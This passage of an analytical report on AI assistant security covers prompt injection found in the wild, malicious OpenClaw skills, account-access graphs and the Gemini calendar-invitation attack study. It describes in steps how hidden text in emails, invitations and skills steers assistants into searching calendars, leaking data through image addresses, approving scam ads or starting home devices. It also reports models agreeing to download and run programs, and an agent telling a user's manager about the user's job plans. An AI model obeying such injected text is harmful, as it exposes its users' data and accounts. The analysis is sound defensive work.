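
Security companies have described the same web in more alarming terms. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, presents twelve cases and concludes that criminals are "actively" weaponizing the technique. Sewani of Forcepoint reached a similar conclusion the following month in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Both companies sell products that block such pages.

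Some of their cases are plainly criminal. In a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, Unit 42 found hidden text instructing an AI ad reviewer to approve the ad. The company had first reported this page in December 2025, and believes it was the first known attempt of its kind. It knows of no confirmed case of such text fooling an ad reviewer in real use. Another site carried instructions for AI agents with payment powers to send $5,000 through PayPal. That site appears in both companies' collections, so adding the two together would count it twice.

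Other cases look more like jokes. Sewani's list includes one page with a prompt to write a poem about corn and another with a prompt to keep saying "cows". A third is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise. The page that supposedly steals an API key, a password for software, also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle. Unit 42 found that the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past content moderation (9.5 percent). It did not say how many pages it searched, so these figures don't show how common the attacks were.

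Shared wording across sites is weak evidence of a criminal organisation, because people copy each other's jokes and warnings. Sewani thought it pointed to organised tools, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compared the Forcepoint and Google reports, noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95 percent of injections, but no evidence of coordination.

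Even a request for private data can be hard to classify. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. Someone who saw only the prompts would probably have recorded them as attempted theft. Unit 42's article also opens by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational, so a crude search for prompt injections would count that too.

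### Phishing emails for people and assistants

The clearest sign that criminals have started to target assistants in mailboxes came on 7 October 2026, when the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the person saw what looked like internal correspondence with a password-protected attachment, while the assistant also received hidden text. That text could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. The assistant might then tell someone to open an email they had ignored.

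The hidden text costs almost nothing to add because the criminals are sending the email anyway. When the cost per message is near zero, so is the break-even share in the earlier profit formula, and this kind of attack can be profitable even if few recipients use an assistant. It may therefore spread before attacks that rely on the assistant alone. But Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and its report does not establish that any assistant passed on the false message.

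Other reports from 2026 point in the same direction but don't give a rate. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for the technique. The same month, the security organisation OWASP again ranked prompt injection first among risks for applications built on language models. The difficulty is that experts rank the danger first but have few incidents to go on, as the headline *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) indicates.

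### OpenClaw and its malicious skills

The self-hosted assistant OpenClaw comes closer to a natural experiment, because it became popular very quickly and criminals could reach its users through a public registry called ClawHub. ClawHub is the main place to find "skills", the packages users add to extend OpenClaw. Each skill is built around a file of plain-language instructions that tell the agent how to do a task, and some also contain scripts.

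Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, date OpenClaw's viral rise to early 2026. They found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June. More of the skills listed in June dated from March than from any other month. By June, ClawHub had recorded 62.3 million downloads. Downloads don't reliably indicate the number of users, since one person can download many skills and some downloads are probably automated. The median skill had 515 downloads, yet 78 percent of skills had no stars or comments. ClawHub also counts installations, but Xiong and Zhang found those figures too low to rely on.

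Criminals were active on ClawHub before most of these skills were published. Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January and on 1 February disclosed a campaign later known as ClawHavoc. By 5 February another security team, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). One account had published 677 of them. The skills installed infostealers, which copy passwords and other credentials from a computer.

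OpenClaw attracted a large campaign within weeks of becoming popular, whereas Macs had been on sale for decades before Flashback. One reason is that the attackers didn't need to search for users, because nearly everyone who browses ClawHub uses OpenClaw or plans to, however few people use it elsewhere. Publishing a skill was also easy, requiring only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. The victims may have been unusually valuable too. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 35 percent of them belonged to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency.

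The attack mostly used an old technique. About 86 percent of the skills in that collection included instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake "prerequisite" first. Criminals used OpenClaw's popularity to deliver ordinary malware in a new way, which supports the idea that attackers follow users. The attack is weaker evidence that they have learned to profit from hijacking an assistant's connected accounts.

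### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Published counts range from 76 to 1,184, partly because researchers examined different collections and required different levels of proof.

| Source of the count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, disclosed 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Company's audit of ClawHub |
| Later reporting on the same problem | More than 10,700 | More than 824 | About 7.7% | Updated count as ClawHub grew |
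| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Manual confirmation of some flagged skills |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Confirmation of malicious behaviour, across public registries |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% | Automated scan, test runs and manual checks |

The first three rows are company figures cited in *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own measurements and those in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) are better guides to how common malicious skills were, because both papers examined large collections and describe how they confirmed each case. Both found that less than 1 percent of skills were malicious.

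The much-quoted figure that 20 percent of ClawHub skills are malicious is hard to trust without a date, because the registry is growing so fast. *SkillGate* (2026) gives that share for the 1,184 skills from ClawHavoc, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the technology company Cisco for "over 800" skills and the same 20 percent. For both to be right, ClawHub must have had about 5,900 skills in the first case and about 4,000 in the second. The first total is plausible, because *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports more than 5,700. But by the time ClawHub had 10,700 skills, 824 malicious ones made up less than 8 percent.

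Copies of the same skill inflate some counts. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed cases and counts a skill again if someone republishes it under a new name, which it notes bad actors often do. Its count also misses some cases, because the researchers did not have time to review every skill their scanner had flagged.

Malicious skills can also be hard to recognise. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation-editing skill that has the agent run a "backup" script after each edit. The script sends the file to a stranger's server. A backup step looks normal in the skill's instructions, and many legitimate scripts send files over the internet, so a checker has to read the instructions and the script together.

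Automated scanners often disagree about such cases. ClawHub displays verdicts from three of them, and Xiong and Zhang compared the results for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three agreed on only 446, so someone could report either number as the registry's count of dangerous skills on the same day. Most of the flags meant "suspicious" rather than "malicious". Xiong and Zhang also had two people judge a sample of 180 skills. The best scanner caught about 61 percent of those that deserved a warning, and the worst caught about 22 percent.

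Malicious skills may have become rarer as ClawHub grew, since the first campaign was exceptionally large. The table seems to show this decline, but each row uses a different method, and a snapshot misses skills that have already gone. New malicious skills also kept appearing. In late June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more, including two infostealers for Macs.

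OpenClaw's history therefore supports the claim that criminals arrived soon after users did. It does not show that attacks kept increasing with the number of users, or that each user's risk rose. There is also no comparison group, such as a similar assistant with an equally open marketplace that never became popular.

### Separating more attacks from more users and more reports

The number of reported attacks depends on three things:

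reported attacks = users × attacks per user × share of attacks reported

If the number of users doubled and the share of attacks noticed and reported rose from 5 to 15 percent (invented numbers), reports would increase sixfold even if attacks per user stayed the same. Both the number of users and the share of attacks reported have probably risen since 2025. Khodayari and colleagues describe their dataset as the first web-scale collection of injections found in real use, and many research teams began counting malicious skills in the same few months.

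"Attackers follow users" could mean only that total attacks rise in proportion to the number of users, in which case Ruth's own risk stays the same. Under the break-even model, though, attacks on each user should also rise once an assistant is common enough to be profitable to attack, so her risk would increase. To test this, researchers need a rate for each assistant, such as attempted injections per million emails it reads, and the number of people who have connected a mailbox to it.

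Only providers have most of that data. OpenAI or Google could publish monthly figures for attempted and successful attacks, separating theft from pranks and advertising. They would need to keep the detection method fixed or also run each new detector on stored samples of older messages. Otherwise, a better detector could make attacks appear to rise when they had not.

Outsiders could measure part of the attack rate with decoy mailboxes. They could run the same number each month, expose the addresses in the same places, and record what share of the phishing emails they receive contain instructions for an AI. Growth in users or press coverage could not directly explain a rise in that share. The wording of the emails might also show which assistants the senders were targeting, so researchers could check whether popular products attracted more attempts than obscure ones. Spam archives could extend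 the series back to before November 2025.

For OpenClaw, researchers need a dated record of every skill submitted, including those ClawHub later removed, with the publisher and the number of real installations. Download counts can't substitute for installations, because the ClawHavoc attackers inflated theirs. Researchers also need labels for malicious skills, and some already exist. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) covers 67,453 skills, including some that people had verified as malicious, but its first public release left out those human labels. Other evidence has become harder to get. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of skill files went offline and ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments.

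None of the counts in the table shows how many people lost something by installing a malicious skill. A skill that nobody installed counts the same as one that emptied a hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

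## How connecting accounts turns one break-in into many

The harm an attacker can do through an assistant depends on what its user has connected. The blast radius is everything the attacker gains from one break-in. For Ruth's dot, it includes her mail, files, work chats and shopping account, and anything the attacker can reach through them.

One way to work out a blast radius is to draw the user's accounts as a graph, with an arrow from A to B wherever control of A gives access to B. An attacker who takes over one account can reach the others that the arrows lead to from it.

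Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, used a formal version called an account access graph, which four of them had introduced in 2019. Its points, or vertices, include accounts, devices, passwords and fingerprints. Access can require several things at once, so arrows of the same colour mark things that are needed together, and each colour marks an alternative way in. Opening a locked phone, for instance, requires either the phone and its PIN (two red arrows) or the phone and the owner's fingerprint (two blue arrows). Formally, the graph is G = (V, E, C), where V is the set of vertices, C is the set of colours, and each arrow in E has a start, an end and a colour.

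An access set is a minimal group of vertices that is enough to get into an account, either directly or through other accounts. The unlocked phone has two, {phone, PIN} and {phone, fingerprint}. Hammann and colleagues scored how central each vertex was by counting the access sets it appeared in, giving less weight to sets that also contained other vertices.

### Email was already a hub

Most websites let people who forget a password reset it by email, so someone who breaks into a mailbox can often get into many other accounts. In *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined 239 popular websites and found that 92.5 percent relied on email for resets. At 81.1 percent of the sites, someone who could read the registered mailbox needed nothing else to take over the account.

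*The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2025) found much the same in tests of 50 major websites in late 2024. Of the 49 that allowed login with a single factor, such as a password, 44 could be entered by someone with access to only the owner's email account. Eight of those 44 offered direct login by email, and the other 36 could be entered by resetting the password.

Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, makes it harder for a thief to get from one account to another but does not always prevent it. Wang, Arora and Reiter write the rules for access in logical notation. If an account (X) requires a password (P) and a text-message code (S), the rule is X ⇐ P ∧ S. If email (E) can reset the password, then P ⇐ E, and substitution gives X ⇐ E ∧ S. A thief who controls the mailbox no longer needs the password but still needs the text-message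 code.

Of the 33 sites that offered two-factor authentication, 18 let users reset their password by email alone even when two-factor authentication was on. Twelve of the 33 accepted an emailed code as the second factor. If a site does both, a thief with access to the user's email can reset the password and receive the code needed to log in.

A thief only needs to read the owner's email to carry out this attack. The thief can request a password reset on the shop's own website, then open the message and follow the link. Permission to read mail but not send it can therefore still lead to control of other accounts. The owner may notice the reset message, and some sites block logins that look unusual, but neither is certain to stop the thief in time.

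### Which arrows are new

Suppose Ruth's ChatGPT login and supermarket account both use her Gmail address for recovery, and her Slack account uses her work address. Connecting the dot changes her graph as follows.

| Arrow | Before the dot | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail to supermarket | Present, through password resets | Unchanged |
| Unlocked laptop to Gmail, Slack and supermarket | Present, if she stays logged in | Unchanged |
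| Dot to Gmail, Calendar and Drive | Absent | New, within the scope Google enforces |
| Dot to Slack | Absent | New, within the scope Slack enforces |
| Dot to supermarket | Absent | New, with nearly all of Ruth's own powers |
| Gmail to ChatGPT login | Present, but led only to her chats | Now leads to the dot and everything it can reach |

The last row is easy to overlook because Ruth did nothing to create that arrow. Before she connected the dot, a thief in her personal mailbox could not read her work chats. Now the thief may be able to reset her ChatGPT password, open the dot and ask it to search Slack. A second factor on her ChatGPT login could block this route, unless the code also comes by email.

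An assistant connected to accounts that a person otherwise keeps separate links them together. Five of the 20 people Hammann and colleagues interviewed deliberately kept some accounts separate, such as work and private ones, mostly to cut down on spam and notifications. Nine of the 20 graphs had two or more parts with no arrows between them, though some gaps may only reflect accounts that people forgot to mention.

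The graph leaves out one important route. It doesn't include a stranger who emails Ruth, because the stranger controls none of her accounts, but hidden instructions in the email might still steer the assistant. A threat model can add "can send Ruth an email" as a starting point, with an arrow to the assistant's dot for an attack that works only some of the time.

Graphs like this also go out of date. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the method to cover how users and attackers add and remove ways in over time. Ruth can add an arrow with one click, and it may remain after she no longer needs it. The Hacker News warns that when employees who connected personal agents to work systems leave, their employer may have no process for cutting off the agents.

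### Five accounts with and without an assistant

Some invented numbers illustrate how much an assistant can change the risk. Suppose someone has five separate accounts, each with a 1 percent chance of being broken into in a given year, and each break-in costs $1,000. The expected loss is 5 × 0.01 × $1,000, or $50 a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of losing all five accounts in the same year is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion.

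Connecting all five accounts to an assistant with its own 1 percent chance of a break-in raises each account's chance of loss to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent, because an account is safe only if neither it nor the assistant is broken into. The expected loss rises to $99.50, and the chance of losing everything to just over 1 percent.

| Accounts lost in a year | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
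|---|---|---|
| None | 95.10% | 94.15% |
| One | 4.80% | 4.75% |
| Two | 0.097% | 0.096% |
| Three or four | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| All five | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |
| Expected loss | $50 | $99.50 |

Connecting the accounts to an assistant roughly doubles the expected loss but makes total loss 100 million times as likely. The expected loss depends only on how likely each account is to be lost, not on whether the losses happen together. Total loss means losing all five accounts in the same year, which takes five unlikely break-ins without the assistant but only one with it.

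Connecting the accounts only slightly raises the user's chance of losing at least one in a given year, from 4.9 to 5.85 percent. But in about one in six of the years with a loss, the user now loses every account.

Connecting a sixth account to the assistant raises the worst-case loss from $5,000 to $6,000, while the chance of losing every account stays at about 1 percent. If the six accounts were separate, that chance would be 1 in a trillion.

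Even the average may be too low, because losing five accounts at once is probably worse than losing one account five times. Someone can use their mailbox to recover a shopping account, but they may struggle to prove who they are if they have lost both. If losing all five costs $20,000 rather than $5,000, the expected loss is about $249.50 with the assistant and still $50 without it.

### What the independence assumption hides

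Real accounts depended on each other even before assistants arrived. Suppose one of the five is a mailbox that can reset the passwords of the other four. Anyone who breaks into the mailbox also gets the other four accounts, so the chance of losing all five is already 1 percent.

| Setup | Expected loss | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent accounts | $50 | 1 in 10 billion |
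| The same, with an assistant | $99.50 | 1% |
| Mailbox can reset the other four | $89.60 | 1% |
| The same, with an assistant | $138.70 | 1.99% |

For a person whose mailbox gives access to all their other accounts, the assistant therefore doubles the chance of losing every account. This estimate is more realistic than the 100-million-fold increase, but still substantial.

The assistant may not be independent of the accounts either. Suppose the assistant's login can be reset by email but no other account can. An attacker who breaks into the mailbox can then get into the assistant, and through it the rest, so the figures are the same as in the last row. Ruth could protect her other accounts from email resets and still lose the benefit if she forgot to do the same for ChatGPT.

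Accounts share other weak points. Three of Ruth's five connections (Gmail, Calendar and Drive) belong to one Google account, so a thief with her Google password gets all three. In 14 of the 20 setups that Hammann and colleagues studied, a device was the most central vertex. One participant said that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone". *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) maps how personal details found in one account, such as a citizen ID number, can also help an attacker pass the checks on another.

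A phone and an assistant may give access to the same accounts, but a thief usually has to steal phones one at a time, while an attack on assistants can reach many users at once.

### Three ingredients for stealing data

Some permissions become dangerous only in combination, so a list of connected accounts does not fully describe the risk. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three things that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. The attacker puts instructions in that content to make the assistant retrieve the private data and send it out.

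Willison points out that an assistant without an email tool can still leak stolen text by loading an image from a web address, because the address can contain the text.

A mail connector that can read and send supplies all three ingredients on its own. Other products need several connectors to supply them, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If *a* connectors bring in content from outsiders, *b* reach private data and *c* can send something out, there are *a* × *b* × *c* combinations to check, with each connector counted in every group it belongs to. With *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, there are 12. Adding one mail connector that belongs to all three groups raises this to 3 × 4 × 3, or 36.

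Multiplying the three numbers gives zero if any one of them is zero, so a provider can block this kind of theft by removing one ingredient completely. A design guideline called the Rule of Two is based on this idea. Willison listed more than a dozen products with such flaws and noted that their makers had usually fixed them by removing the route for sending data out. Users who combine tools from different makers have nobody to do this for them.

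*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,360 public MCP servers for these roles and found 128 that could bring in outside content, 155 that could reach private data and 96 that could send data out. Only two servers could do all three, so a reviewer who checked each server separately for the full set would have flagged those two and passed the other 1,358. But choosing one server from each group also gives the full set, and there are 128 × 155 × 96, or about 1.9 million, ways to do that.

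Nobody installs all of those servers, so the product shows how many combinations there are to check but is a poor measure of any one user's risk. Combinations that leak data were still easy to find. Zhao, Hou and colleagues built ten, and nine leaked data in their 2025 tests. A web-page reader, a file reader and a Gmail sender together leaked data in 8 of 10 trials, while a combination ending in Slack did so in only 2. These success rates depend heavily on the model.

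### Two harmless permissions

An assistant that can both read files and use the internet can leak a file by reading it and sending it out. A tool with only one of these abilities can't, because it either can't read the file or can't send it.

A malicious tool can steal data from another tool without connecting to it directly. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrates this with a weather tool that cannot query a bank itself, but can get the assistant to do so through a banking tool and pass on the answer. Each request looks normal on its own, and as *MCP-38* (2026) notes, only the pattern across requests reveals the theft.

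In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how common such pairs are among the OpenClaw skills on ClawHub. They checked 1,520 skills against ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. On their own, 651 skills passed. An automated check flagged 22.25 percent of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills.

Most of these flags were false alarms. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200, and after weighting, their judgments put the share of real risks at about 18 percent. The team estimated more roughly that about 4 percent of all the pairs, or some 8,600, were dangerous, and a registry that scans skills one at a time would miss all of them.

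A dangerous pair of skills can do harm only if a model decides to use it. Wang, Qian and colleagues asked several models to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 started to do so in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the team varied only the installed skills, compliance was highest with none installed, when the model complied in 17 of 18 trials. In this test, the skills did not make the model more willing to misbehave, but they do determine what a willing or deceived model can reach.

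A graph with plain arrows can't represent a theft that requires both A and B. Neither alone allows the theft, so there should be no arrow from either to "data stolen", and the graph will look safe even when someone has both. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that when some outcomes require several abilities at once, checking two sets of abilities separately cannot guarantee that they are safe together. As Spera acknowledges, security researchers have known the basic phenomenon for decades. The coloured arrows in an account access graph can already express it, since two arrows of one colour mean that both are needed, but whoever draws the graph still has to know which combinations to include.

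### Memory and conclusions drawn across accounts

An assistant can also reveal something that none of the accounts contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes a case with no attacker, in which an agent sees a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid, along with traces from other tools. It infers that the user may be planning to join a competitor and includes this in a report to the user's manager. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic effect, in which pieces of unclassified information reveal a secret when combined.

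*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which a calendar entry, an earlier conversation and the assistant's later recommendations might each look innocent but together reveal that the user is having medical treatment.

A thief who steals a mailbox and a calendar has to work out what they reveal together, whereas one who hijacks an assistant can ask it for the conclusion. Limiting each connector separately does not solve the problem, because each permission may be reasonable on its own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits must also cover what an assistant derives from its sources. It lists possible methods, such as labelling data so that software can track where it goes, but presents none as a settled answer. Combining sources is also much of what people want from an assistant, so a strict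 limit would make the product less useful.

Stored memory can keep private data exposed after an account is disconnected. Suppose Ruth's dot reads a letter from her doctor in March and saves a note about it. She disconnects Gmail in April. In May, the dot reads a web page that contains hidden instructions. The dot can no longer read her mail, but it can still read the note, so memory counts as a source of private data in the a × b × c formula and needs its own vertex in the graph.

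*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) shows that someone who sees an assistant's tool calls, but not the conversation, can infer personal attributes that the user never stated. A provider that keeps detailed logs of these calls to catch attackers therefore creates another collection of data worth stealing.

### Password managers, single sign-on and financial aggregators

People already trust several other products with access to many accounts. A password manager stores a user's passwords. Single sign-on lets a person log in to other sites with a single account, often with Google or Facebook. Li and colleagues found that 136 of the 239 sites they examined offered it. A financial account aggregator collects balances and transactions from several banks, usually for a budgeting app or a lender.

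| Product | What it holds | Can it use the access while the user is away? | Does it act on text written by strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password manager | Passwords | Usually not, if only the user can unlock the vault | No |
| Single sign-on | The power to log in to linked sites | The provider could | No |
| Financial aggregator | Bank tokens or passwords | Yes | Hardly at all |
| AI assistant | Tokens, passwords, cookies and copies of data | Yes | Yes |

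The study by Hammann and colleagues shows both the strength and the weakness of a password manager. One participant kept passwords in an encrypted file in cloud storage. Several devices could open the storage, but reading the file also required a password. That password had by far the highest centrality score in the participant's graph, because so many accounts depended on it. Still, a thief who copied only the file could not have read the passwords. An assistant like Ruth's dot can't have quite the same protection, because its provider has to unlock the tokens while she is away.

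A thief who breaks into a single sign-on account gains something closer to what an assistant would give them. *How to end password reuse on the web* (2018) notes that single sign-on stops people from reusing passwords at the linked sites, but that losing the central account can affect all of those sites. The thief often gets full control of the user's account at each site, which may be more than an assistant's token allows. Synced passkeys, a newer replacement for passwords, involve a similar tradeoff. According to Wang, Arora and Reiter, the safety of these passkeys depends on the company that stores them and on the user's account there.

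Financial aggregators and assistants connect to accounts in similar ways. Some aggregators have logged in as customers with their bank passwords, much as Ruth's dot does at the supermarket, while others use tokens. But an aggregator mostly processes numbers with ordinary software. If a stranger writes instructions in a payment description, a conventional aggregator will display the text without following it.

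Of the four, only the assistant is designed to read strangers' messages and decide what to do next. Experience with the other three is a good guide to credential theft from an assistant, but is of little use for understanding hijacking.

### When one access point is safer than many

There is still a good argument for concentrating access in one account. Most people can't protect 50 accounts well, but they may manage to protect one. A specialist company can watch that account for unusual activity, and a user who suspects a break-in can shut off access in one place.

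Li and colleagues designed a defence called SEAR, in which the email provider requires an extra check, such as a text-message code, before anyone can open a password-reset message. This would protect accounts at every site that sends resets to that provider, without those sites having to change anything. A mail connector could similarly keep reset messages away from an assistant, which seldom needs them.

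Concentrating access lowers the average loss only if the new access point replaces weaker ones or makes them safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone reuses one weak password pattern across five accounts, and each has a 3 percent yearly chance of a break-in. Single sign-on cuts the direct risk to 0.5 percent per account but adds a 1 percent risk of a break-in at the central login. Each account's total risk falls to 1 − 0.995 × 0.99, or about 1.5 percent. With the same $1,000 loss per account, the total expected loss falls from $150 to about $75 a year.

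The chance of losing all five accounts at once still rises, from about 1 in 41 million to about 1 percent if the original break-ins were independent. Reused passwords make break-ins far from independent, so the real increase would be smaller. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on whether the person could cope with losing all five.

Ruth does not get the benefit, because her dot does not replace her old logins. She can still sign in to Gmail, Slack and the supermarket as before, and so can anyone who steals her passwords. In the formula, the dot adds its own risk and leaves the direct risk unchanged. It could lower that risk only indirectly, for instance by warning her about phishing or getting her to replace a weak password.

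An assistant's provider has an advantage in monitoring because it can see activity across connected accounts. If a hijacked dot reads a file from Drive and posts it in Slack, Google sees a normal file request and Slack sees a normal message, but OpenAI can see both and may recognise the combination. The services often can't tell who is acting. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists this as one of four recurring failures in the incidents it examined, along with permissions that are too broad and last too long.

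Limits on the access point matter as much as monitoring. *AI Identity* (2026) uses the term "privilege concentration" for an MCP server that puts many tools behind one login, so that an intruder gets the permissions of all of them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a partial remedy for agents that pass tasks to other agents. It proves that if each agent receives no more access and no larger a risk budget than the one above it, an attacker who takes over an agent cannot exceed that agent's limits. The proof depends on an accurate list of what each agent can reach. If the list includes a mailbox but omits the accounts that the mailbox can reset, the true blast radius is larger than the calculated one.

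Revoking access quickly also takes preparation. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) advises organisations to keep an inventory of every connector with its scopes and expiry date, to use separate identities for reading and writing, and to test that revocation works. Many existing connectors would make this hard. An analysis cited in *Agent Authenticator* found that, of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, only 8.5 percent used OAuth, while 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which often stay valid until someone revokes them.

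One switch helps most when the thief has broken into Ruth's ChatGPT account but not into the provider's systems. If thieves have copied tokens from the provider, as has happened to other companies that hold them, turning off the dot may not be enough. Ruth would then have to remember which accounts she had connected, revoke access at Google and Slack, and change her supermarket password.

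## Hijacking an assistant through the content it reads

An attacker who can't steal Ruth's tokens can try indirect prompt injection. Suppose a stranger wants to know who she is meeting next week and sends her an email that looks like a restaurant newsletter. The stranger hides instructions for an AI assistant below the menu, in white text on a white background.

The next morning Ruth asks her dot to summarise her new mail. The dot fetches the messages, including the white text. The model treats the stranger's instructions as part of its task and searches her calendar, which it has permission to do. It then loads an image from the stranger's website, using a web address that contains the names of the people she is meeting. Ruth gets a normal summary and has no reason to suspect anything.

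| Step | What the attacker needs to know | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The content arrives | Ruth's email address | A spam filter, or a setting that keeps out strangers' invitations |
| Ruth makes an ordinary request | What people usually ask assistants to do | A request that doesn't involve the message |
| The assistant reads the content | How to make the message likely to come up, for example by being recent | Software that screens text from outsiders |
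| The model treats part of it as an instruction | Wording that works on this model | Training the model to ignore such text |
| The assistant uses a connected account | Which tools users tend to connect | A narrow scope, or a request for Ruth's approval |
| Data or an action leaves her control | A way out that the product allows | Blocking unknown web addresses, or asking Ruth again |

Ruth's email address is the only item in the middle column that is specific to her. The attacker can learn the rest by opening an account with the same assistant and experimenting, and most of it applies to every other user. If her dot checks new mail on a schedule, the attacker doesn't have to wait for her to ask it to.

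The break-even formula combined all these steps in one number, q, the share of an assistant's users on whom an attack works. As a made-up example, suppose 80 percent of the messages get past the spam filter, the assistant reads half of those, the model obeys 5 percent of the ones it reads, and a quarter of the resulting actions go through. Then q is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.5 percent, the value used earlier. Halving any one of these rates halves q, so a provider can reduce q even if the model still obeys some of the messages.

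### The Gemini invitation study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that an attacker could attack Google's Gemini assistant with just a laptop and the victim's email address, even without expertise in attacking AI models. They tested their attacks on three versions of Gemini (the website, the mobile app and Google Assistant), using only their own accounts.

The attacker puts instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared file. The instructions take effect only when the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, recent emails or files.

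Gemini divides its work among specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. As a precaution, Google allows only a central "orchestrator" to start them, so the calendar agent can't open a window by itself. But the calendar agent passes its output to the orchestrator, including the malicious title. The title contained instructions to wait for the user's next everyday remark, such as "thanks". The orchestrator then started the home agent as if the user had asked for it.

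The paper describes 14 scenarios in five classes. It rates the risk of each before and after the defences the researchers recommended.

| Class | How it works | Scenarios, with risk before and after defences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers in the current conversation | Abusive language (high, low); spam (medium, very low); phishing (very high, medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Plants a lasting instruction in Gemini's saved information | Disinformation (low, very low) |
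| Tool misuse | Misuses the agent that read the content | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium, very low) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Starts a different Gemini agent | Opening windows (critical, medium); switching on a boiler (high, low); switching lights (high, low) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium, very low); locating the user (high, low); filming the user through Zoom (critical, medium); stealing meeting details (very high, medium); stealing emails (critical, medium); a worm (critical, medium) |

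The evidence for these scenarios varies. The disinformation case relies on another researcher's demonstration, and the phishing case extends the spam one. The researchers argued that the worm was possible but did not run it. They did carry out two thefts, but took only the titles of six meetings in one and the subject line of an email in the other.

The risk-rating method comes from a standard for cybersecurity in cars. A scenario's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks need only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skill (2), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request from the user (2), with no particular timing (3). These scores average 2.5, and 2.4 or above counts as "very likely".

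"Very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt. It is not a probability, because none of the six scores measures how often the attack works.

The paper reports that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but only 10 of the 14 scenarios it lists, or 71 percent, are in that range. The higher figure probably comes from counting the Zoom attack twice, which gives 11 out of 15, because the researchers demonstrated it by two routes.

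With all the defences in place, the likelihood score falls to 7/6, or 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". The researchers assumed that getting past the defences would take an attacker several months. If it took less than a month, the score would rise to 1.33 and all six medium risks would become high. Automated tools that search for working attacks could plausibly save that much time.

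The researchers say scaling the attack takes negligible effort, since reaching more victims only means sending more invitations. This closely matches Herley's definition of a scalable attack. Calendar settings limit it somewhat. Google lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. Nassi and his co-authors expected most people to keep the default, partly because Google warns that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. An attacker who has already exchanged emails with the victim may get past the known-senders option. Some of the attackers the researchers consider, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend, would already have exchanged emails with the victim.

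The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious web addresses and a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google says all users had these defences before the paper came out. It also says its engineers tested them against the original attacks and many variations, but it gave no figure for how many variations still worked. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

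### Theft without a click from Microsoft 365 Copilot

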